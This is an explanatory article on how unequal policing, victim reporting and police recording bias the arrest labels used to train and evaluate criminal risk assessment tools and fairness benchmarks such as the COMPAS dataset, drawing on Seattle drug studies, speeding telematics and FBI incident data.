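# Label bias in crime data from unequal policing, and its effect on fairness benchmarks

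## From an offence to a label in a dataset

Courts, probation services and parole boards use statistical tools to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. To build and test such a tool, researchers need past cases in which they know who offended again, but they almost always know only whom the police arrested. Label bias arises when the gap between offending and arrest differs across groups, and unequal policing is one of its main causes.

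Suppose Adam and Ben leave the same jail in the same week, and a year later each is walking home with a gram of cocaine in his pocket. Adam lives in a district where officers patrol on foot and stop people often, and one stops him, finds the cocaine and arrests him. Ben lives where a patrol car passes twice a week, and he gets home without being stopped. In a dataset that follows released prisoners for two years, Adam is labelled a recidivist, meaning someone who offended again, and Ben is not. Ben's label would be wrong even if the dataset included every prisoner the state released, so this fault is different from an unrepresentative sample.

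Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) analyse a similar case in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, and neighbourhood has little effect on how much anyone offends. Because heavier policing makes an offence more likely to lead to arrest, the person in the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably offended less and will probably offend less in future. A model that predicts arrest from past arrests and neighbourhood still ranks that person as higher risk, which is correct as a forecast of arrest.

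The common account that police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, and that crime records therefore tilt against Black citizens, fits American drug arrests well but robbery arrests badly. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) repeats this account. Following an offence through the system shows why the fit differs.

### Who decides, and what drops out

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes law enforcement as a funnel, with all criminal activity at the top and prison sentences at the bottom. An offence enters the funnel when a victim or third party reports it, or when an officer comes across it.

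Victims and witnesses therefore make many of the first decisions, and they often decide against calling the police. The US National Crime Victimization Survey covers crimes experienced by a large sample of households, whether or not they reported them. Using its data, Tapp and Coen (2025) estimate in *Criminal Victimization, 2024* that 48% of violent victimizations and 30% of property victimizations came to police attention. The share was 75% for motor vehicle theft and 25% for other household theft. People may not report a crime because they fear reprisal, expect no help from the police, think the matter is private or trivial, or don't want to get the offender into trouble. The figures for rarer crimes vary considerably from year to year (robbery rose from 42% in 2023 to 73% in 2024, while rape and sexual assault fell from 46% to 24%), and the 2024 estimates are based on about half the usual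 sample, so a single year's figure deserves some caution.

Even the count of unreported crime depends on how interviewers ask about it. In 2024, statisticians gave half the households in the NCVS the old questionnaire and the other half a redesigned one. The old version yielded an estimate of 6.7 million violent victimizations for that year, and the new one yielded 8.2 million, according to Truman and Tapp (2026) in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*. There is no complete record of offences against which to check either estimate.

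Police then decide what gets recorded. An officer who finds an offence can make an arrest, issue a fine or citation, or let the person go with an informal warning, which usually leaves no record. Reports from the public can also end without a crime record or an investigation. Police sometimes classify a complaint as "unfounded", meaning they concluded that no crime took place. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang et al., 2021) cites evidence that the FBI's national incident database leaves such cases out, so a complaint that officers wrongly dismissed would be missing from the statistics.

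To make an arrest, the police have to identify a suspect, find that person and choose to act. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports that agencies cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes. Clearances include arrests and cases closed by "exceptional means", such as when the suspect has died or the victim will not cooperate. Multiplying these shares by the survey's reporting shares gives a rough estimate of the share of all offences that are cleared. Violent crime without simple assault, the survey's closest match to the FBI's violent category, had a reporting share of 60%, so the estimate is a little over a quarter. For property crime it is about one in twenty. The two sources cover different years and slightly different crimes, and exceptional clearances push both estimates above the true arrest rate.

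Police or prosecutors, depending on the jurisdiction, then decide whether to charge. Weak evidence or a reluctant witness can end a case at this point. After a charge, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in custody. People in custody have little chance to reoffend in the community, so researchers can test a tool's predictions of reoffending only on people who were free.

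The last stage is the court, which acquits some people who did nothing and some guilty people against whom the case was weak. A dataset that uses reconviction as its label should therefore mark fewer innocent people as offenders than one that uses rearrest, but miss more people who did offend. Records can also leave out arrests made elsewhere. The arrest file from Harris County, Texas, that Zilka and colleagues analyse has no information from other jurisdictions, so a person whose only new arrest was in the next county appears not to have been rearrested.

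### Offences that police find and offences that people report

Police-discovered offences enter the record because an officer found them. Drug possession, speeding and drunk driving are the standard examples. The people involved have little reason to call the police, so the chance of detection depends mostly on where officers are and whom they stop. An officer who discovers one of these offences also has a suspect, because the person is present, and then only has to choose between an arrest and something milder.

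Victim-reported offences, including most robberies and burglaries, enter the record because a victim or witness told the police. The police may know about such a crime without knowing who did it. The chance of arrest depends on whether the victim calls, whether witnesses cooperate, and how much effort detectives put in. More patrol cars may help, but police can still solve few robberies in a neighbourhood with many officers.

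The division between offences that the public reports and offences that police find is not strict. Officers sometimes witness an assault, and neighbours sometimes report drug dealing. Still, the two kinds of offence can bias the label in opposite directions. For drugs, *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. White offenders are therefore missing from the data more often.

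For reported violence, by contrast, the 2021 study by Fogliato and colleagues of incidents in 16 states found that police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a White offender and 42% of cases with a Black offender. Much of that gap comes from low arrest rates in places where a large share of offenders are Black, and the gap nearly disappears for murder and rape. But for robbery and assault, arrest data miss Black offenders more often than White offenders.

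The direction of the bias therefore depends on which offences a dataset counts. A label for any rearrest mixes offences that victims report with offences that police discover themselves, and most arrests in existing data are for lower-level offences. A label for violent rearrest covers mostly victim-reported offences.

### What a risk assessment tool predicts

A risk assessment tool is a scoring rule or model that estimates a person's risk from facts about them, typically age and criminal history. According to Zilka and colleagues, the tools in American courts often predict failure to appear at trial, or rearrest within a fixed period, either for any offence or for a violent one. Past arrests are usually inputs as well, so uneven policing affects both the data the tool uses to make a prediction and the outcome it is trained to predict.

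COMPAS is a proprietary risk assessment tool from Northpointe (now equivant) that courts in several US states use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A dataset that joins COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, to records of rearrest within two years became a widely used fairness benchmark. Researchers use it to compare methods by accuracy and by a fairness measure.

Researchers use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending mainly because the data are available. Police and courts routinely record arrests with a name and a date, so researchers can link them to a person's earlier risk score. Undetected offences leave no such record, yet the aim is to predict offending. Fogliato and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that a crime harms society whether or not an arrest follows, so the fairness question is whether a tool predicts crime without bias. *Falsifying Discriminant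 Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), which uses the COMPAS data, accepts two-year rearrest as a proxy for recidivism but calls that choice debatable because many crimes go undetected and enforcement varies.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) observes that the algorithms it studies estimate the likelihood of a new arrest for any misdemeanor or felony, when the outcome that matters is whether the defendant will commit a crime, especially a violent one. The estimate can be higher or lower than the likelihood of that outcome.

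### True labels, recorded labels and the detection rate

Some notation helps to keep offence and arrest apart. Write Y* for the true label: Y* = 1 if the person committed an offence in the period studied, and 0 if not. Write Y for the recorded label, which is what the dataset holds, usually an arrest or rearrest. The detection rate d is the probability that a person who offended has a record saying so:

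d = P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1)

If the police never arrested anyone who had done nothing, the share of a group with a recorded offence would be the share who offended, multiplied by d:

P(Y = 1) = d × P(Y* = 1)

If 400 people reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000, and d is 0.75 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, the dataset shows 300 recidivists in the first and 200 in the second. An analyst who sees only Y would conclude that the first group reoffends 50% more often. Dividing each group's recorded share by its d would recover the true rates, but the dataset contains no information about d, so it has to be estimated from other sources, such as surveys of victims or of drug users.

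A label can also err in the other direction, when the police arrest someone who committed no offence. If f is the probability of that happening to a person with Y* = 0, the equation gains a term:

P(Y = 1) = d × P(Y* = 1) + f × P(Y* = 0)

Many analyses set f to zero. Fogliato and colleagues do so in the main text of the 2020 paper to simplify the algebra, but they say the assumption is implausible. Wrongful arrests are hard to study because the usual data don't identify them, and there is evidence that they may make up a considerable share of arrests, even for the most serious crimes. Some wrongful arrests still produce a correct label, since a man arrested for a burglary he did not commit may have committed another that nobody solved.

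Clearance figures count offences, while d is defined per person, so d can't be read directly from them. Someone who commits more offences has more chances of being arrested. If each offence carries a 5% chance of arrest, independently of the others, a person who commits one has d = 0.05 and a person who commits ten has d = 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 0.40. Frequent offenders are therefore more likely to appear in the data than occasional ones, and d varies within groups as well as between them.

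### The fairness measures

Most fairness measures compare a tool's ratings with the labels. Suppose 300 people in a group of 1,000 have a rearrest on record. The tool rates 350 people in the group high risk, including 200 of the 300 with a recorded rearrest.

| Measure | Out of these people | The share who are | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | labelled as offending | rated high risk | 200 of 300 (67%) |
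| False positive rate | labelled as not offending | rated high risk | 150 of 700 (21%) |
| Positive predictive value | rated high risk | labelled as offending | 200 of 350 (57%) |
| Calibration | given the same score | labelled as offending | say, 60 of 100 with a score of 8 |
| Demographic parity | everyone in the group | rated high risk | 350 of 1,000 (35%) |

The false negative rate, which is one minus the true positive rate, is 33% here. A tool satisfies a fairness measure when the number is the same for each group. Calibration requires the rearrest rate to be the same for each group at every score. If 60% of White defendants with a score of 8 are rearrested, 60% of Black defendants with a score of 8 should be too. The choice of measure matters. The dispute over COMPAS began when the newsroom ProPublica compared error rates while its critics looked at positive predictive value and calibration.

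Demographic parity needs no label because it only counts ratings. Every other measure in the table can be defined against either Y or Y*, but a dataset of arrests yields only the version against Y. If a tool had rated Ben high risk, he would count as a false positive and raise his group's false positive rate, because the dataset has no arrest for him. Against Y* he would be a true positive, since he did commit an offence.

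## How patrol and enforcement decide which offences are recorded

Ben, the released prisoner in the earlier example, got home with his cocaine because no officer was on his street to stop him. For police-discovered offences like his, the number recorded equals the number committed multiplied by the detection rate, measured here per offence instead of per person. For drug possession, that rate depends on whether an officer encounters the person, stops and searches them, and then makes an arrest. More patrols make an encounter more likely, and a department that encourages stops and searches makes a search more likely. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two districts carry drugs. If the police catch 6% of them in one district and 2% in the other, they record 60 offenders in the first and 20 in the second. Zilka and colleagues reverse this calculation to estimate how many offences took place.

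Detection rates for street drug dealing can be very low. In *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle*, Beckett (2004) reports that observers counted 394 drug transactions in 40 hours around Broadway, a shopping street in the city's Capitol Hill neighbourhood. Police made 294 drug arrests in the same area between January 2004 and September 2007. When so few offences lead to an arrest, a few extra officers could double the number recorded with little change in the number of offences committed.

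### How a gap between places becomes a gap between races

Officers can treat everyone they meet alike and still produce a racial gap in the record. It is enough that Black and White residents live in different places and that patrols are heavier in some places than in others. Take the two districts above, and suppose that half of the 2,000 people carrying drugs are Black and half are White. Of the 1,000 Black offenders, 800 live in the heavily policed district. Of the 1,000 White offenders, 800 live in the lightly policed one. Each group's detection rate is then an average over the places where its members live:

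Black offenders: 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 2% = 5.2%

White offenders: 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.8%

The police catch 52 Black offenders and 28 White offenders, although the two groups offend equally and officers within each district are as likely to catch a Black offender as a White one. If both groups were spread evenly across the city, both rates would be 4%.

Unequal treatment within a district multiplies this gap. If officers in both districts were also 1.3 times as likely to catch a Black offender as a White one, the Black detection rate would rise to about 6.8%, and the ratio between the groups from 1.9 to 2.4. Arrest records alone don't show how much of the gap comes from differences between districts and how much from unequal treatment within them.

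Where and how people commit an offence also affects whether police record it. In a 2002 national drug survey, Black respondents were twice as likely as White respondents to buy marijuana outdoors and three times as likely to buy it from a stranger. Someone who buys from a friend in a private home is unlikely to meet a patrol or an undercover officer, even in a heavily policed district.

### Drug arrests in Seattle

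Testing whether real detection rates differ like this requires a measure of offending that does not come from the police. Beckett, a sociologist at the University of Washington, built one for drug delivery in Seattle. Delivery in Washington State covers any knowing transfer of an illegal drug, including sharing it with a friend. For two weeks in April 2002, surveyors at five of the city's needle exchanges, where people who inject drugs swap used needles for clean ones, asked people which drugs they had obtained in Seattle and the race of whoever supplied them. The 553 people whose answers she used described 909 deliveries. Beckett compared these with 2,146 delivery arrests from January 1999 to April 2001, which came from undercover purchases, search warrants and other narcotics investigations.

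| Drug | Black share of deliveries | Black share of arrests | White share of deliveries | White share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | 7.3% | 16% | 55.1% | 45% |
| Methamphetamine | 7.4% | 9.1% | 81.5% | 64% |
| Crack cocaine | 46.9% | 79% | 40.6% | 8.7% |
| All serious drugs | 14.5% | 64.2% | 51.4% | 17.6% |

The bottom row has the most striking figures, but they are the least useful because the survey and the arrests cover different mixes of drugs. Heroin made up 59% of the deliveries in the survey and crack only 3.5%, while about three quarters of the arrests involved crack. The comparison is fairer for heroin alone, where a Black person who delivered the drug was nearly three times as likely to be arrested for it as a White person who did. The crack figures show a disparity in the same direction but are based on only 32 reported deliveries, and the methamphetamine figures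 are based on only 11 arrests.

The survey has weaknesses. Only about 47% of the people who came to exchange needles agreed to answer, and Black visitors agreed less often than White ones. Beckett adjusted the heroin answers to match everyone who came, which changed the Black share of deliveries by about 0.2 percentage points. People who inject drugs may also buy from different suppliers than people who smoke or snort them. A public defenders' project commissioned the work for a court case about selective enforcement, so the survey is not a disinterested source. Street observation gives the survey some independent support. Over 100 hours in two open-air drug markets, an ethnographer and two assistants found that White people were the largest group of sellers in both.

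Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst (2006), in *Race, Drugs, and Policing*, attribute the racial gap in Seattle's drug delivery arrests to the police department's organisational policies. The choice of which drug to target seems to have mattered most. Beckett, Nyrop and colleagues (2005), in *Drug Use, Drug Possession Arrests, and the Question of Race*, report that undercover officers asked for crack in over two thirds of the operations in which they tried to buy drugs. Some refused heroin or powder cocaine when a dealer offered it. Beckett later found that the pattern had continued in 2005 and 2006, when 67% of the people arrested for delivering a serious drug were Black, compared with 8% of the city's residents. Excluding all crack arrests lowers that share to 19%, while excluding all arrests in the precinct that includes downtown lowers it only to 61%. The detection rate therefore depends on what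 officers are looking for as well as how many of them are on a street.

Possession arrests show a less uniform pattern than delivery arrests. Beckett and colleagues compared them with the needle exchange survey and with admissions to publicly funded drug treatment. They excluded people whom a court had ordered into treatment, since any skew in arrests would have carried over into that group. For marijuana, 36.4% of the people arrested were Black, against 27.7% of those in treatment for it and 6.2% of those who reported using it at the needle exchanges. The treatment figure is probably the better guide, because the survey reached few marijuana users and most people who inject drugs in Seattle are White. For heroin, 13.5% of the people arrested for possession were Black, against 21.6% of those in treatment, so by this measure possession arrests missed Black users more often than White ones.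 Heroin delivery arrests in Seattle had the opposite skew, missing White dealers more often than Black ones.

### Drug use and drug arrests across the country

National figures lack this detail but cover far more people. Like the surveys cited earlier, The Sentencing Project's *One in Five* (2023) reports similar rates of drug use among Black and White Americans, yet about one in four people arrested for drug offences are Black, compared with 14% of the population. The Sentencing Project campaigns for changes to the justice system, and its comparison leaves out possible differences in how often each group uses drugs, which drugs they use, where they buy them and whether they sell them.

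The same source describes one way in which detection rates come to differ between groups. Officers search 6.2% of the Black drivers they stop, 9.2% of the Latino drivers and 3.6% of the White drivers, and they are often less likely to find drugs or weapons on the Black and Latino drivers they search. The lower success rate suggests that officers search these drivers on weaker grounds, but the extra searches still add offences to the record. If, for example, officers found drugs or weapons in 25% of searches of White drivers and 20% of searches of Black drivers, that would be 90 White drivers and 124 Black drivers for every 10,000 stopped in each group.

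### Speeding measured by phone

Speeding is easier to measure than drug use, because a phone in a moving car records the car's speed whether or not an officer is watching. Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, used phone data from about 25 million trips by 270,000 drivers in ten American cities. For each police beat (a small patrol area), they calculated the share of driving time spent at least 15 km/h (about 9 mph) over the limit. That share was almost unrelated to the share of residents who were not White, with a correlation of 0.04.

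They then compared this with records of nearly 800,000 speeding stops. Their statistical model predicts the number of stops in a beat from the total driving time there, the share of that time spent speeding and the share of non-White residents. On average across the ten cities, a beat where 75% of residents were non-White had about 20% more speeding stops than a beat where 75% were White, after adjusting for how people drove. That average is only just statistically significant, and results vary widely between cities. The model's coefficients imply nearly three times as many stops in the mostly non-White beat in Mesa, Arizona, but only a little over half as many in Houston. A dataset of speeding records from Houston would therefore tend to miss speeding in non-White neighbourhoods, contrary to the usual account of over-policing.

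This spread seems to arise because officers enforce speed limits in very few places. In each city, neighbourhoods with 10% of the population accounted for 56% to 76% of speeding stops. In a segregated city, the choice of a few roads can decide which group appears in the records. The racial make-up of stopped drivers also tended to match that of the beat (a correlation of 0.83), so where officers enforced the limits did affect which racial groups they stopped.

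The phone data did not include drivers' race, so the study cannot show whether officers treated two drivers on the same road differently. The dates also do not fully match. The phones recorded driving in 2019 and early 2020, while the Mesa stops, for example, come from 2014 to 2016. When all traffic stops are counted, including those for broken lights and other faults, the mostly non-White beats had more stops in all ten cities. But Cai and colleagues had no independent measure of those other violations, so some of the difference could reflect how common they were.

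### The people whom officers saw and did not stop

Researchers often study unequal treatment by using police records of stops to examine what happened next. The political scientists Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo argued in 2020 that this can hide the bias researchers are looking for, because the records leave out people whom officers observed but chose not to stop. If race affects that choice, the Black and White people in the records are not comparable, even if the two groups on the street were.

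An invented example shows how stop records can hide bias against Black pedestrians. Officers watch 1,000 Black and 1,000 White pedestrians. They stop the 100 people in each group who behave suspiciously, and arrest 40 of the Black pedestrians and 30 of the White ones. They also stop another 100 Black pedestrians for trivial behaviour that they ignore in White pedestrians, and arrest 10 of them. Officers are harsher on Black pedestrians in both stops and arrests, and arrest 5% of all the Black pedestrians they watch, compared with 3% of the White ones. But an analyst who has only the stop records might conclude that officers were harsher on White pedestrians, because 30% of their stops led to arrest (30 of 100), compared with 25% for Black pedestrians (50 of 200).

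Adding more stop records cannot solve this problem, because they all leave out people who were not stopped. A better test starts with everyone who was at risk of a stop. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) does this for 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida, using location data from their phones to measure their speed even on trips when no officer pulled them over. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33% more likely to get a speeding ticket than White drivers travelling at the same speed, and they paid higher fines. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute cautions that the result may not hold for drivers outside Lyft or outside Florida. People who drive for a living spend more time on the road than most, and may be more careful because they could lose work over a ticket.

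Speed cameras offer another comparison, because no officer chooses which drivers to ticket. In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024) used phone location data from about 46 million trips in the Chicago region to estimate the racial mix of drivers on each road, based on the areas where the drivers lived. On roads with cameras, camera tickets matched the mix of road users more closely than police stops did, though Black drivers were still more likely to get a camera ticket. The city also chooses where to install cameras, and they only record speeding in those places.

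### Do patrols simply follow calls and serious crime?

Many defenders of heavy patrols in Black neighbourhoods say that residents ask for them. Departments send officers where people call for help and where violence is worst, and officers sent because of shootings will also find drugs. On this view, a racial gap in drug arrests reflects the distribution of serious crime and calls rather than police prejudice.

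There is evidence that enforcement partly tracks where people offend and where callers report crime. In the ten cities that Cai and colleagues studied, officers made more speeding stops where people sped more. In Seattle between January 2004 and September 2007, about 65% of the suspects described in drug-related emergency calls were Black, compared with 53% of the people arrested on drug charges. (The first figure excludes calls in which the caller gave no race or described a mixed group.) Across areas of one to several blocks, the number of drug calls accounted for about half of the variation in drug arrests. However, the downtown drug market accounted for 11.4% of the city's drug arrests but only 4.5% of its drug calls.

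However, emergency calls are a doubtful measure of who breaks drug laws. Callers report what they can see, so they miss most indoor dealing, and they may be quicker to suspect a Black stranger than a White one. The comparison excluded about two in five of the Seattle calls because the caller gave no race or more than one. Fewer than 5% of drug calls there led to an arrest. Beckett had earlier compared the city's arrests for drug delivery with written complaints from residents and with crime rates, and concluded that neither explained the racial gap. The two sides disagree partly about which kind of complaint to count, and they also studied different years.

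Other comparisons adjust for less. Cai and colleagues adjust for speeding but not for calls or violent crime, so officers may have been in some neighbourhoods for other reasons and made speeding stops while they were there. The Florida comparison holds speed constant. The national comparison of drug use with drug arrests does not adjust for calls or serious crime.

The reason for a patrol matters much more to whether a police department acted fairly than to whether a label is accurate. Even if robberies brought officers to the district where they caught Adam, the dataset is still wrong about Ben. A department could have good reasons for every patrol, and the offenders missing from its records could still be mostly White. For victim-reported offences such as robbery, the bias can go in the opposite direction.

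### When enforcement changes, so does the record

If crime records depend on enforcement, they should change when enforcement changes, even if people behave much as before. Beckett reports that the Black drug arrest rate in the United States rose from about 650 per 100,000 people in 1980 to 2,907 in 2000, while the White rate rose from about 350 to 463. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate rose from under two to over six during the "war on drugs", when police made far more drug arrests and shifted their focus to crack.

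Since then the gap has shrunk. Black people made up 36.4% of those arrested for drug offences in 2002, according to Beckett and colleagues, and about one in four in recent years, according to The Sentencing Project. Research from 2020 by Beckett and Marc Brydolf-Horwitz, as summarised by the sociology website The Society Pages, links the narrower gap to a slowing of the drug war. A model trained on arrests from around 2000 would have learned a much stronger link between race and drug arrests than one trained on recent data. Drug use and drug markets also changed over those decades, so national trends cannot show how much of the narrowing came from enforcement alone.

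When policing changes within one city, behaviour has less time to shift. The police department in Oakland, California, has been under federal court oversight for 23 years, longer than any other American city's. Eberhardt (2026) writes in *After 23 Years of Oversight, Oakland’s Police Reform Offers New Hope* that stops of Black civilians there fell by 43% after the department introduced new policies and training. The article is an opinion piece, and Eberhardt, a Stanford psychologist whom the plaintiffs' lawyers invited to Oakland as an expert in 2014, has a stake in the reforms.

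The Oakland figure counts stops, and arrests may have fallen by less. Officers who have to make fewer stops would probably drop the least promising ones first, and those seldom lead to an arrest. But when a stop that would have uncovered drugs doesn't happen, the offence isn't recorded. To the extent that arrests fell with stops, a risk assessment tool trained on Oakland's older records would overestimate how often the police now rearrest Black residents for drug possession, even if they carried drugs as often as before.

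## How victim reporting and police response change the record

A fall in stops like Oakland's should have little effect on the number of robberies in the record, because victims bring most robberies to the police. A victim-reported offence has to pass two filters before it can affect anyone's recorded label. Somebody has to report it, and then the police have to record it as a crime and arrest the person who did it. Measured per offence, the detection rate is the product of these steps:

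d = P(reported) × P(recorded, if reported) × P(arrest, if recorded)

If victims report half of all robberies, and the police record 90% of those reports and make an arrest in 30% of the recorded cases, then d, the share of robberies that lead to an arrest, is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 13.5%. A gap between groups at one step can offset a gap at another, so data on one step alone can be misleading about how d differs between groups.

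Victims and witnesses make around 80% of crime reports and police at the scene make about 6%, according to research cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024). The most common reason people give for not reporting a crime used to be that it was too trivial, but now it is that the police could do nothing. Victims' failure to report crimes and police failure to record them can also affect different groups. In a study of Kensington, the police tended to reject complaints from White working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to complain at all. Wu and Frias-Martinez still combine reporting and recording into a single rate, because police forces hardly ever release the information needed to separate them.

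### How often victims report

The National Crime Victimization Survey measures the first step, whether a crime comes to police attention. Its latest reporting rates are for 2024. The preliminary 2025 results from Truman and Tapp don't include reporting rates, and the full report is due in 2027. The table uses Tapp and Coen's figures for the share of victimizations that came to police attention.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
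|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |
| Burglary | 42% | 41% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Other household theft | 25% | 25% |
| All violence, White victims | 42% | 48% |
| All violence, Black victims | 56% | 51% |
| All violence, Hispanic victims | 48% | 48% |
| All violence, Asian and Pacific Islander victims | 29% | 40% |

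The crime analyst Jeff Asher, in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, thinks the rise in reporting of serious violence most likely comes from the smaller sample in 2024. The survey's margins of error are also too small. The statistician Sharon Lohr (2025) explains in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* that they leave out measurement error and any bias from people who don't respond. Only about 49% of the people selected in 2024 responded. The rates for simple assault and burglary, which barely moved, are safer to rely on than the rate for robbery.

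Black victims reported violence more often than White victims in both years, though the difference shrank from 14 points to 3. Many Black Americans distrust the police but may still call them. In a 2006 survey by Bobo and Thompson, 93% of Black respondents and 90% of White respondents said they would call the police about a burglary at home. However, only 35% of the Black respondents expected the police to take them seriously, compared with 60% of the White respondents.

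Reporting varies more with the victim's age than with race. Victims aged 12 to 17 reported only 22% of violence to police in 2024, while those aged 65 or older reported 58%. Many of the people who attack teenagers are probably teenagers themselves, so arrest data are likely to miss young violent offenders more often than older ones.

### Does police violence stop people from calling?

Crime reporting can also change over time. In October 2004, White off-duty police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, after a party. The *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* broke the story on 6 February 2005. In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) used the city's emergency call records to test whether residents reported less crime after the story was published.

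Desmond and colleagues counted the weekly 911 calls about crime in 596 small areas of about 1,000 residents each, from March 2004 to December 2005. Their model fits a straight line to the calls before the Jude story, then allows a sudden change followed by a curve. The estimated effect is the gap between that curve and the continuation of the earlier line. The model also adjusts for season, lasting differences between areas and the crimes police recorded in the same week. They estimated a net loss of about 22,200 calls, more than half of it in Black neighbourhoods, and an effect that lasted over a year. The data for the Jude analysis end 47 weeks after the story, so the last part of that effect presumably comes from extending the curve.

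Zoorob (2020) disputed this result in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, finding that it depended on an outlier in the final week of data. Without that week, the same model shows no statistically significant effect on total calls or on calls about violence. An extreme value at the end of a fitted curve can change its whole shape, including the drop it implies 46 weeks earlier. Methods that relied less on distant weeks also found no decline in Black or White neighbourhoods, and the raw number of calls stayed stable around the time of the story.

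In their reply, *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020) accepted that Zoorob had found a potential outlier. They also argued that temperature and season matter, since the story came out in February and calls in Milwaukee fall in winter and peak in summer. If calls would normally have been rising, a flat count could hide a loss. But the original model already adjusted for the month, and its result disappeared when one week was removed. The figure of 22,200 missing calls is too fragile to use as an estimate of unreported crime.

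Later research compared 911 calls with gunshot detection data, which don't depend on anyone calling. Brown University's *The Ripple Effects of Police Violence on Community Reporting* describes a study of 13 large American cities, where 911 calls fell while gunshots rose after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. City Journal's *Did George Floyd Death Weaken Trust in Cops* objects that the study may have picked up a decline in policing instead of a decline in trust. If officers pulled back, that could have increased shootings.

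Whether calls to police fell relative to crime matters more for a label than why they fell. Most violence happens between people of the same race, so if residents of Black neighbourhoods did call less, many of the offenders who escaped arrest would have been Black. The missing calls would also make a forecast of crime hot spots less likely to pick those neighbourhoods.

### Arrests after a violent crime reaches the police

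The 2021 study by Fogliato and colleagues measures what happens after the police record a violent crime. It covers about 3.5 million incidents from 2007 to 2016 in 16 states that sent all their crime data to the FBI's incident database. Each incident had one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or White. The researchers left out incidents with more than one offender or victim because the database does not show, for instance, which of two robbers held the gun. They also excluded cases that police cleared without an arrest.

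Simple assaults, the least serious of the five offences, make up about three quarters of the data, so they largely determine the overall arrest rates of 56% for White offenders and 42% for Black offenders. The table gives, for each offence, the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | All White offenders | All Black offenders | White offender, White victim | Black offender, White victim | White offender, Black victim | Black offender, Black victim |
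|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 73% | 71% | 71% | 66% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 27% | 22% | 23% | 27% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 37% | 21% | 30% | 17% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 62% | 51% | 51% | 43% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 58% | 49% | 47% | 42% |

For robbery and both kinds of assault, police were less likely to make an arrest if the victim was Black, and also less likely if the offender was Black, regardless of the other person's race. Black people who robbed or assaulted Black victims were therefore the least likely to be recorded as offenders.

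These figures include only incidents in which the police knew the offender's race. That matters most for murder, because an unsolved killing may leave nobody who can describe the killer. Police made an arrest in about 70% of the murders in the table, but in only 58% of all murders in the 16 states. If unsolved killings with no description of the killer more often involve Black offenders, the true racial gap for murder is wider than six points. The database also counts most Hispanic people as White. The 16 states don't include California, Texas, New York or Florida, so the study provides no direct evidence about Broward County, where the COMPAS data come from.

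### Memphis and Nashville

Differences between places explain much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville and the area around it, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, the arrest rates for Black and White offenders were similar.

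Suppose that each city had 1,000 assaults and that its police arrested Black and White offenders at exactly the same rate. Memphis would have 890 Black offenders and 110 White ones, and Nashville 570 and 430. The totals for the two cities would then be:

Black offenders: (890 × 26% + 570 × 54%) / 1,460 = 37%

White offenders: (110 × 26% + 430 × 54%) / 540 = 48%

The result is an 11-point gap, even with no difference in treatment inside either city. The actual gap for the two cities combined was 15 points. The remaining 4 points probably come from small gaps within each city. Such gaps averaged 4 points across the 14 core cities that Fogliato and colleagues examined.

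Detroit has a similar effect on Michigan's figures. Police there made an arrest in 20% of simple assaults, compared with 43% in the rest of the state, and the city had 36% of the state's assaults by Black offenders but 2% of those by White offenders. In South Carolina, core cities and the surrounding areas had similar arrest rates, but police agencies with a larger share of Black offenders still tended to make fewer arrests, as they did in most of the states.

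The same arithmetic gave the opposite result in the earlier example of the two drug districts. Heavy patrols raise the detection rate for drug possession where many Black people live, while low arrest rates in cities such as Memphis and Detroit lower the detection rate for assault. A Black resident of one of these cities could be more likely than a White suburban resident to have a drug offence on record, but less likely to have an assault on record, even if both had committed the same offences.

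### Neglect of victims or distrust of police

Fogliato and colleagues discuss two main explanations for the lower arrest rates. One is that police neglect Black victims. A department with limited resources may put less effort into robberies and assaults in poor Black neighbourhoods, while murder and rape still get attention because they are more serious and leave officers less discretion. The lower arrest rates for assaults on Black victims fit this explanation.

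Staffing levels are less clear evidence of neglect. Agencies with a larger share of Black offenders had slightly more officers per resident, but they also had more crime, and their number of officers per incident was unrelated to the offenders' race. Any neglect would have to be in how departments used their officers, which the data don't cover.

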